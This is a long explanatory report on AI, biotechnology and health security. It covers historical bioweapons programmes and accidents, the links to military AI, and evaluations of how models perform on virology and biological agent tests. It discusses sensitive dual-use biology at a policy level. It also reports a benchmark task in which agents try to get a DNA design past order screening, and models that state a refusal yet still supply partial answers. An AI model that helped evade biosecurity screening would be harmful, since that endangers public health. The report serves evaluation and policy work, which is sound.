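# AI, biotechnology and global health security: the biological risks, their links with military AI, and the safeguards

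## What global health security, biological AI and military AI are

Global health security is the ability of countries, separately and together, to prevent, detect and respond to disease threats that cross borders. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect that ability because it now helps people do biology by explaining research papers, suggesting why an experiment failed and designing proteins that do not exist in nature. This help serves medicine and basic research, but some of it could also help a person start an epidemic or make one worse, on purpose or by accident. Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, warn of attacks and suggest targets. It is an open question whether governments should assess the biological and military risks together.

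### Health security, biosafety and biosecurity

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, defines health security in its short overview page *Health security* as activities that reduce the danger from acute events threatening people's health across regions and borders. The definition in the glossary of WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) also covers animals, crops and the environment, and extends to later generations as well as other countries. A wheat disease that never infects people would fit the glossary's definition but probably not the overview page's. WHO works across borders because airlines carry billions of passengers a year and defences at a national frontier cannot keep a disease out.

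The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international organisations and private companies, divides the work of global health security into preventing outbreaks, detecting them early and responding fast. Its *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* applies all three to threats of any origin, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. This breadth is practical because an outbreak's origin may be unknown at first. Attribution, which means finding out how an outbreak originated and who was responsible, may take far longer than the disease takes to spread.

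Biosafety and biosecurity cover different failures. WHO defines biosafety as the containment practices that "prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release". A technician catching an infection from a leaking sample is a biosafety failure. Biosecurity is the protection and control of biological agents, and of the related data, equipment and skills, against "unauthorized access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or release", so it would cover a colleague stealing the sample. Intent usually distinguishes the two, but WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* also places accidental unauthorised access and loss under biosecurity, so a vial that nobody can account for is a biosecurity problem even if nobody meant any harm.

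INHR, an organisation that brings Chinese, American and other experts together to discuss military AI, also applies the terms "biosafety" and "biosecurity" to software. In its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), biosafety also covers faults, such as a model's false answers, that could lead to serious unintended harm. Biosecurity also covers the theft of sensitive biological data or of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work.

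Much of the difficulty in this field comes from dual-use knowledge and tools, which can be used to help or to harm. A method for predicting which mutations let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone trying to make a virus that evades immunity. For this reason, WHO's glossary distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, including information. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The distinction is particularly important for AI because a model's high score on a biology test is evidence of a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on who uses the model, what other resources they have, and what obstacles they face.

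### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the most familiar example. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, to predict or design biological things.

A student whose harmless bacterial culture will not grow can describe the procedure to a general-purpose AI model in plain words and get back a list of likely causes. A drug researcher might instead need a protein that binds firmly to one particular target in the body. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, a biological AI model, designs such proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reports that across seven targets AlphaProteo's designs bound between 3 and 300 times more strongly than those from earlier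 methods. Many AI-generated designs fail to work as intended, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and researchers have to make and test them to find the ones that do.

Anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot, while the output of a protein design model has traditionally meant little to a person without training. That difference is shrinking. Software developers have added chat interfaces to biological design tools, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and call on other programs, can operate these tools for the user. Chan and colleagues also describe a case in which Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, independently designed protein binders that worked in the laboratory. The distinction between general-purpose and biological models is still useful for describing how a model was developed and who is likely to use it, but it is a poor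 guide to what a determined user can do with several models at once.

Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Most such tools are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies already downloaded, whereas a company that hosts a chatbot can change its rules or close a user's account.

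### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

More than 50 experts met in Washington in June 2025 to discuss AI and biology. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), they thought AI may change biological risk in two ways. It may lower the barriers to difficult work, so that more people can attempt it, and it may raise the ceiling, so that skilled people can attempt more ambitious work. Participants tended to connect lower barriers with general-purpose models and a higher ceiling with biological models.

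Lower barriers matter because older safeguards assume that only a few well-funded institutions can do certain kinds of biology, so a government can watch them. Once many more people can do it, a very small share with bad intentions may be enough to cause trouble, and there will be more mistakes by honest but inexperienced people. A higher ceiling involves few people, perhaps a state programme or an expert insider. The worry there is how severe the effects of what they produce could be and how long they would need to produce it.

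Researchers try to find out whether either change is happening by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and notice bad answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. States and groups with comparable resources may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more because they have the staff and facilities to use it. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or specialists, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists the question among the gaps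 in the evidence.

The usual reason for doubting large uplift is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Analysts disagree about how strong a barrier this is. Some think the field has overstated it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, including through live audio and video advice. The Federation of American Scientists sensibly warns against assuming that an impressive answer on a screen means success in the lab, or that today's obstacles will remain.

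### From an intention to an outbreak

To cause an outbreak deliberately, a person would need first knowledge, then materials, then successful laboratory work, and then a release. The disease would then have to spread from person to person, and the authorities would have to fail to stop it early. Accidents begin at the laboratory stage, without hostile intent, and natural outbreaks begin at the point of spread. Because the last stages are common to every origin, spending on disease surveillance and vaccines helps whatever the cause.

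Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so what matters most about an AI system is whether it helps at the stage where people actually get stuck. In an invented example, someone might have a one-in-two chance of mastering the knowledge and, having done so, a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding in the laboratory, which makes their overall chance one in two hundred. An AI system that made the knowledge certain would only double that overall chance. A system that raised the laboratory chance to one in ten would multiply it by ten, and one that did both would multiply it by twenty.

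AI may affect some of these stages far more than others. Its clearest effects so far are on knowledge and design, which people work on at a computer. Chan and colleagues conclude that physical tasks have benefited much less. Materials are a separate obstacle, because advice alone does not supply controlled substances or equipment. One important way to turn a digital design into physical material is to order DNA from a company that makes it. Synthesis screening, which checks these orders and the customers who place them for signs of danger, is a safeguard at that step. In the laboratory, AI can advise people, and robots can do some of the handling in facilities that have them.

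Headlines about AI-made viruses also understate how far a design is from a pathogen that can spread. A new genetic sequence still has to be turned into a living thing, which may not be dangerous to people. Chan and colleagues found no published study that had taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation, although they see the gap between those stages narrowing.

AI can reduce biological risk by helping people respond to outbreaks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models, which learn patterns from many protein sequences, to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

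### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, not only in weapons. A study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), groups the main uses into command and control, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and office support. For example, one system may search satellite images for vehicles, another may predict when an engine will need repair, and a third may simulate an opponent in an exercise. Autonomous weapons are the most debated use. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common description of them as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

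In a crisis, the most important uses of AI are early warning and decision support, which help people understand what is happening or what they could do about it. Their speed is attractive but also worrying. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such system in June. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a September hearing in Washington at which critics feared that people would be unable to check what the machine proposed. A commander may still make the final decision but have no time to find out whether the options rest on a mistake.

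A false warning of an attack can do much more harm than a bad forecast of spare parts, which only wastes money. How much harm it does depends on when it happens. In quiet times officers have reason to doubt the warning and time to check it, but in a crisis they already expect an attack, so the warning seems plausible, and they may have only minutes to respond. If they put their forces on alert, the other side sees a real military movement and has to decide what it means. The error has then produced real evidence of hostile preparation, which correcting the software will not remove.

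When UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for views on military AI, governments named shorter decision times, loss of human control, miscalculation and unintended escalation among the main dangers, according to Bruun and colleagues. Many saw the greatest danger in systems that support decisions to use force. Guterres urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that only humans will decide whether to use them.

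Institutions differ on whether to discuss military AI together with biology. The United Nations keeps its work on military AI separate from its work on civilian AI, and gave its new scientific panel on AI a non-military mandate. The dialogue that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, began with military AI and added a working group on biotechnology in May 2024. The case for joining the two subjects is that their risks may be correlated, meaning they would occur together more often than if they were independent. They might have a common cause, such as hostility between major powers, that raises both risks without either one causing the other. One might also set off the other, for example if a government in a military standoff took an unexplained outbreak for an attack.

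Direct evidence on these risks is scarce, partly because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. Even a study of AI assistance with weapons work could breach national law or the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer from the results what would happen in real weapons work. Other evidence comes from past attacks and accidents, tests of models, records of misuse, expert forecasts and crisis exercises. Each kind leaves a different gap between what people observed and what they want to know. What can each kind of evidence show about these risks, alone and combined with the others?

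## Past weapons programmes, attacks and laboratory accidents

Few countries or groups have tried to build biological weapons, and most of those that tried achieved little. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) count about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never had an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale in war, against China during the Second World War.

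The people in these cases were trying to make weapons, unlike those in experiments with harmless substitutes. However, there are few cases, and the people involved had strong reasons to hide what they did. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) also found that some supposed uses have little evidence behind them and that others did not take place.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in about 1928 and continued for more than six decades, with a workforce that reached tens of thousands. At the end of 1971 its leaders approved a massive expansion, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme became illegal in 1975, when the treaty came into force. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 facilities, many of them run by nominally civilian organisations. Some were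 ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year if a major war with the United States seemed likely.

Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why the Soviet leadership did this, because the documents are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies heavily on former staff of the civilian branch, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Part of his explanation is that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country found that they could "play the military card". Cross and Carus describe something similar in several other countries, where influential scientists pushed for a programme with only a vague idea of how an army would use the result.

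The Soviet programme achieved less than one might expect from the effort put into it. Its expansion was meant to exploit the new molecular genetics, but according to Leitenberg the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Historians doubt whether the Soviet military had a doctrine for using the weapons on the battlefield, because there is so little evidence of one.

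In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that intangible factors, such as how well scientists pass on what they know, can hold back a bioweapons programme that has plenty of money and equipment. Secrecy makes this worse by restricting who may talk to whom.

Published information helped the Soviet programme. Leitenberg reports that it benefited from books by a leading figure in the American wartime programme, and that it apparently copied technical details the US Defense Department had carelessly released. The Soviet Union already had the laboratories and staff to use this information, which would have been much less useful to a group without them.

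### The Sverdlovsk release

The Soviet programme's worst known accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the release to maintenance workers who failed to replace a filter in a vent.

The military then hid the nature of the outbreak from everyone, including local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what it was, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. In an earlier accident, in the 1930s, a senior Soviet weapons scientist unknowingly caught plague at work, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, but Zilinskas credits quick action by the local health authorities with stopping the disease from spreading further.

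Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and this remained the official account for 13 years. The first reports reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, with estimates of thousands of deaths. American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He was not persuaded that the compound was the source, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He had some reason for caution, since the same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge had been discredited.

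Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, admitted as Russian president in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city to work out where the victims had been and compare the pattern with weather records. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Meselson had changed his mind, but a Russian general was still denying the military's responsibility in 1998.

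It took about 15 years to settle the origin of the outbreak, even though it happened in one city with a suspect facility nearby. In a military crisis, governments would have to act much sooner. The programme continued after the accident. The Soviet government set up a replacement facility in Kazakhstan, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three Russian military laboratories remained closed to outside inspection.

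### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse, wanted to kill on a scale few groups have attempted. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied for a doctorate in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes repeated attempts to release biological agents between 1990 and 1993, which harmed no one as far as anyone can tell. The cult's chemical weapons did kill people, most notoriously when members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

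The fullest account of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Their testimony is valuable but hard to check, because some of them were on death row and they were recalling events from well over a decade before.

Aum Shinrikyo was rich and determined, but its biological weapons programme failed completely, possibly because the cult lacked scarce knowledge. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, points out that obtaining a dangerous agent and spreading it effectively both proved far harder than popular accounts of bioterrorism suggest. If lack of knowledge was the cause, the cult might have done better with good technical advice.

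The other explanation is that the cult lacked practical skill and was dysfunctional as an organisation. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," said Richard Danzig, who led the interview project, as reported in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained chemist, by contrast, could follow a recipe. Rosenau himself adds that sound scientific judgement is unlikely in a paranoid and fantasy-prone cult. Bleek thinks the cult's incompetence mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further.

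The second reading seems to fit the evidence better. Aum released material without first showing that it was harmful, and more facts would not necessarily have fixed that. But the two explanations overlap, because people need to know what a good result looks like to notice a bad one. Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult if it had overcome the first. Help with a single step would therefore have changed little, though competent help throughout might have changed a great deal.

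People escaped harm from Aum's biological weapons mostly because the weapons did not work, and the authorities deserve little of the credit. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and police collected samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. After more than 10,000 witness interviews, the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. If that is right, the attacker was an insider with the skill and access that Aum lacked.

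No court tested the case, because Ivins had died in 2008. The FBI had asked independent scientists to review its laboratory evidence, and the National Research Council published their findings in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). They found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Genetic tests were consistent with a link to a flask at Ivins's institute, but the link was less conclusive than the Justice Department had stated. The reviewers did not examine the rest of the criminal case and took no view on Ivins's guilt.

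The reviewers also found no basis for saying how skilled the attacker must have been. The laboratory evidence therefore cannot prove that only an expert can carry out a biological attack, although people cite the letters as proof of this. Others cite them as proof that a lone individual can carry out such an attack, which holds only if the Justice Department was right that Ivins acted alone.

### Why ability and intent have seldom met

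The Soviet Union could make biological weapons but is not known to have used them on a large scale. Aum wanted to use them but could not make them work. Whoever sent the anthrax letters had both the ability and the intent, though the attack killed five people rather than thousands. Japan's wartime attacks on China are the clearest case of a state that could make biological weapons and chose to use them widely.

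Cross and Carus think states have mostly avoided biological weapons because they are not much use to them. A contagious disease is unpredictable and may spread back to and harm the country that released it. A government also cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it has to deny having. France, Britain and the United States gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons instead.

These weapons are also widely abhorred, as the 1972 treaty reflects, and some scholars believe that this taboo is the main reason for restraint. Cross and Carus argue instead that governments found it easy to ban a weapon they considered nearly useless, and that the number of known programmes has not risen even as the norm has come under strain. They consider small, covert uses more likely, such as assassination, sabotage or attacks on an enemy's crops.

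The two explanations are hard to separate this cleanly. Abhorrence pushes programmes into secrecy, and secrecy helps make the weapons useless, since it rules out deterrence and keeps scientists from learning from one another. The count of programmes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert programmes, especially small ones, so a low count could partly reflect programmes they have missed.

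Their argument about usefulness is weaker for a group that wants to kill indiscriminately. They accept this, and name apocalyptic groups as the only non-state actors likely to seek harm on the scale of a pandemic. They report that exhaustive efforts to identify such groups today have found none.

### The false claims about Iraq

Intelligence agencies can also wrongly conclude that a country has biological weapons. In October 2002, American agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons, and believed it was making them in mobile facilities. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and found no mobile programme.

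The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 presidential inquiry, German intelligence questioned him and passed on its findings but would not give the Americans direct access to him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency then circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. The commission warned that many reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

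Analysts were also reacting to an earlier mistake. In the 1990s they had learned that Iraq's pre-1991 biological programme was much larger than they had thought, and that Iraq had deceived them about it. They reasonably suspected that it was doing so again. Over time they became more certain, and some came to treat evidence to the contrary as a further sign of Iraqi deception. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements.

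Some people in the CIA already doubted Curveball when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the biological claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Their doubts never reached Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes the dispute over who was to blame. The head of the CIA's European division says he warned his superiors, and they deny it.

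Prados considers the biological claims a critical part of the public case for war. The government also made nuclear and chemical claims, so the biological claims may not have caused the war on their own. Still, the case shows that a false belief about biology can pass through several agencies and help to justify an invasion, even without an outbreak or attack.

### Whether the old obstacles will last

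This history may suggest that AI will not make much difference, and Ouagrham-Gormley takes roughly that view in a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarises. She argues that AI and other new technologies do not remove the expertise barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. In October 2025, Cross and Carus called AI's effect on the threat from novices and moderately skilled people "untested and unproven", while acknowledging the dispute over tacit knowledge. Trials with novices can test that disagreement more directly than historical cases can.

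The historical record is too small to show how likely a well-resourced group is to succeed. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum Shinrikyo's and the anthrax letters. If a group with Aum's resources had a 50% chance of success, a single failure would still be unsurprising. All the cases described here also happened before anyone could ask a chatbot for help.

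Some of the obstacles look more durable than others. AI gives a government no obvious new reason to want a weapon that might infect its own population, but it could make secrecy less of a handicap. A clandestine group cannot easily consult outside experts, but it could put questions to an AI model in private, particularly one running on its own computers. That would weaken one of the constraints that Ouagrham-Gormley identifies, though it would not give the group's members practical experience or make their leader listen to bad news.

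The number of capable people also matters. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic and that 10,000 people have the skill to do it. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If a million people had the skill and motives stayed the same, the expected number would be one. In reality, skill and motive are probably related. People who have trained for years in laboratories have colleagues, supervision and a career to lose, while someone who gained the same skill from an AI system might have none of these.

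## Tests of what AI models can do in biology

Whether AI could give someone the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked depends partly on what AI models can do by themselves. Researchers test this with sets of hard questions, multi-step computer tasks, and laboratory experiments on things that biological AI models have designed. These tests don't involve human users, so testers can run the questions and computer tasks within days of getting access to a new model. But the results don't show how much the model would help a person.

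### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity group, and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. It has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work in a virology laboratory, including why an experiment has gone wrong. According to SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the test concentrates on dual-use methods and leaves out both general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A high score is therefore evidence of skill in work that resembles dangerous work, but skill in the dangerous work itself has to be inferred.

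A test-taker gets a question right only by selecting every correct answer in a list and no wrong ones. This strict scoring makes scores look low and widens the differences between them. Suppose each question had five statements and someone judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. They would get about 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Someone who judged 85% of the statements correctly would get about 44% right, twice the score for a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

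*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that in 2025, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, the best AI model, scored 43.8%. When compared with each expert on the questions in that expert's speciality, o3 outscored 94% of them. The comparison favoured the humans in some ways, but the test did not let them ask a colleague or run another experiment, as a virologist would normally do when an experiment fails.

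Newer models have widened their lead over experts. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, outscoring every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. By November, OpenAI's newest flagship had scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

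A model could get some of these marks from clues in the wording of the answers. SecureBio's updated version of the test, VCT-v2, is more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too. Shortcuts therefore probably do not explain much of its score.

Memorisation is harder to rule out, because models learn from enormous amounts of published text. One piece of evidence against it comes from SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5, in which three scientists questioned two versions of the model for about 22 hours. When they described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real study that was not yet published. This is only one example, and the scientists' description may have contained hints.

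OpenAI has begun to test the same thing more systematically. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The model cannot have memorised the answers, but with only 21 results, a few lucky predictions could change its score noticeably.

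Comparisons between models also depend on how testers score refusals. SecureBio often reports scores only for the questions a model answered. By this measure, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a related test about especially worrying human pathogens, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been the easier ones, so its rank is very weak evidence of its ability. GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing on either test, which makes its scores easier to interpret.

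Progress has been less even than the VCT scores suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, but it scored lower on SecureBio's molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology. The latter is a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

Many older questions are now so easy that they no longer distinguish one good model from another, a problem known as saturation. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied it for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains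 were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would therefore understate recent progress on the difficult ones.

Several models now outscore all the experts on the VCT. Scores can still rise, but a higher score no longer shows that a model has caught up with more people, and nobody knows how much a rise from 52% to 61% would help someone in a laboratory.

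Passing a question set of this kind does not establish that a model is dangerous, as *Biorisk gym*, a short hackathon paper, rightly argues. *Biorisk gym* also argues that a model that fails can confidently be called safe, but this claim is too strong. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it no tools, and Chan and colleagues point out that the software built around a model can make the whole system more capable than the model alone.

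### Tasks for AI agents

An agent test measures whether an AI agent can complete a task on a computer, which is closer to real research than answering questions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, stresses that biological tools carry different levels of risk. It is mainly concerned with agents that use tools to design or engineer biological things or to plan experiments, and much less with tools that only classify data or check its quality.

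SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives an agent three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that will fit together, trying to get a design past the screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a robot that handles liquids. Chan and colleagues report that every agent the benchmark's developers tested did better than the median human expert on these tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Few benchmarks check digital answers against physical results, as these experiments did.

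Another SecureBio test, ReproBAIT, requires an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. GPT-5.6 Sol's copies averaged 82% of the original tools' performance. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107%, depending on the task, so some of its copies worked better than the originals. This weakens the common precaution of publishing a paper but keeping the tool itself private, because a capable agent may be able to make a reasonably good copy from the paper.

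Agents can also operate existing biological tools. For RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven leading agents could choose a suitable tool for a task, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* They then studied how the agents handled EVEscape, which predicts which mutations might help a virus escape immunity, and ESM3, which generates proteins. The agents could manage the early steps of using both. Lee and colleagues concluded that this could lower the expertise barrier, and called for targeted tests of whether agents can go on to do design work.

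The strength of such results as evidence depends heavily on how the testers designed, ran and scored the test. RAND's 2026 guidance on agent tests deals with these choices, and Society Speaks' *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) presents that guidance for public discussion.

Test runs are hard to score when a model refuses a task but still partly answers it. On the screening task in ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of attempts but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In one task from ABLE, a SecureBio test of protein design, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. A tester could reasonably count such a run as a refusal, count it as a partial success or leave it out, so the same behaviour can produce different results.

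Some failures have little to do with biology. GPT-5.5 occasionally lost marks because it had indented a computer program wrongly. Better software around the model might prevent that mistake without the model learning any more science, so a low score on an agent test may not stay low for long. SecureBio also had expert results for only three of ABLE's nine tasks, so model scores on the other six can't be compared with those of human experts.

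In the most ambitious test so far, Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results in a simulated laboratory, a project that would take weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, with no further guidance once it had started. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a small clandestine group would probably not have. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not yet decided what result would be worrying, and without such a threshold even a very detailed test does not lead to a decision.

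### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In 2025 researchers in California used Evo and Evo 2, two AI models trained on DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a small, well-studied phage and tested about 300 in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working phages, which Chan and colleagues describe as substantially different from known ones.

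The main precaution was to use phages, which do not infect people. The developers of Evo 2 had also excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from its training data, to make the model less able to design such viruses. Further training can weaken this second precaution. Another team used it to give the model a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that could evade immunity.

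Until then AI had designed only individual proteins and genes that worked, so a whole virus was a considerable advance. It is less clear how original the phages were. A later analysis by Black and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that the working genomes were closely related to known sequences. Other researchers have found that sequences from Evo 2 often lack features of natural genomes, such as their large-scale organisation. This evidence shows that the models can design working variants of a familiar virus, but not that they can invent an unfamiliar one. Black and colleagues warn that the safety concern remains, since a close relative of a known virus can still be harmful.

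About one design in 20 worked. If each design had an independent 5% chance of working, researchers would need to test about 59 to be 95% sure of at least one success. Testing that many is manageable with a harmless phage, because a laboratory can quickly see whether it kills bacteria in a dish. No equally simple test would show whether a new virus could spread among people. The phage result therefore depended on cheap, safe testing as well as good design, and someone trying to make a human pathogen would not have such testing.

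Chan and colleagues describe a hierarchy of achievements, from predicting a protein's structure, to designing proteins and genes, to building a living organism, and finally to building one with dangerous properties. The phage work reached the stage of a working biological system. To be dangerous on a large scale, a virus would also have to multiply well in people, spread between them and make them seriously ill. A sequence does not have these properties merely because it is new.

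### Rating biological AI tools

Few biological AI tools have been tested in laboratory demonstrations like this one, so analysts also try to judge their potential for misuse from what is known about them. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They selected 57 leading tools for detailed assessment. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the index covers how relevant a tool's abilities are to misuse, how mature the tool is and how easily people can get it.

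A program's ability, maturity and availability all affect how much attention it deserves. Suppose a program predicts some worrying property of a virus, but is wrong half the time and works only on its author's computer. It deserves less attention than a slightly less powerful program that works reliably and that anyone can download.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes the follow-up project, reports that the index put 13 of the 57 tools in Red, its highest category of concern. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source, which corresponds to eight of the 13. They also report that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's relevance to misuse and its accessibility. Developers therefore do not seem to be restricting access to the riskier tools more tightly. Many are academics who routinely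 publish their software and may never have considered whether to restrict it.

A Red rating is a judgement about a tool's potential for misuse, and does not mean that anyone has misused it. Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. The omission is understandable, since a ranked list could help people who want to misuse the tools, but it also prevents developers and national regulators from looking up a particular tool. The ratings may also become outdated quickly. If an AI agent can operate a difficult tool for its user, or rebuild one that its developer withheld, the tool is more available than it was when the analysts rated it.

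### If-then thresholds

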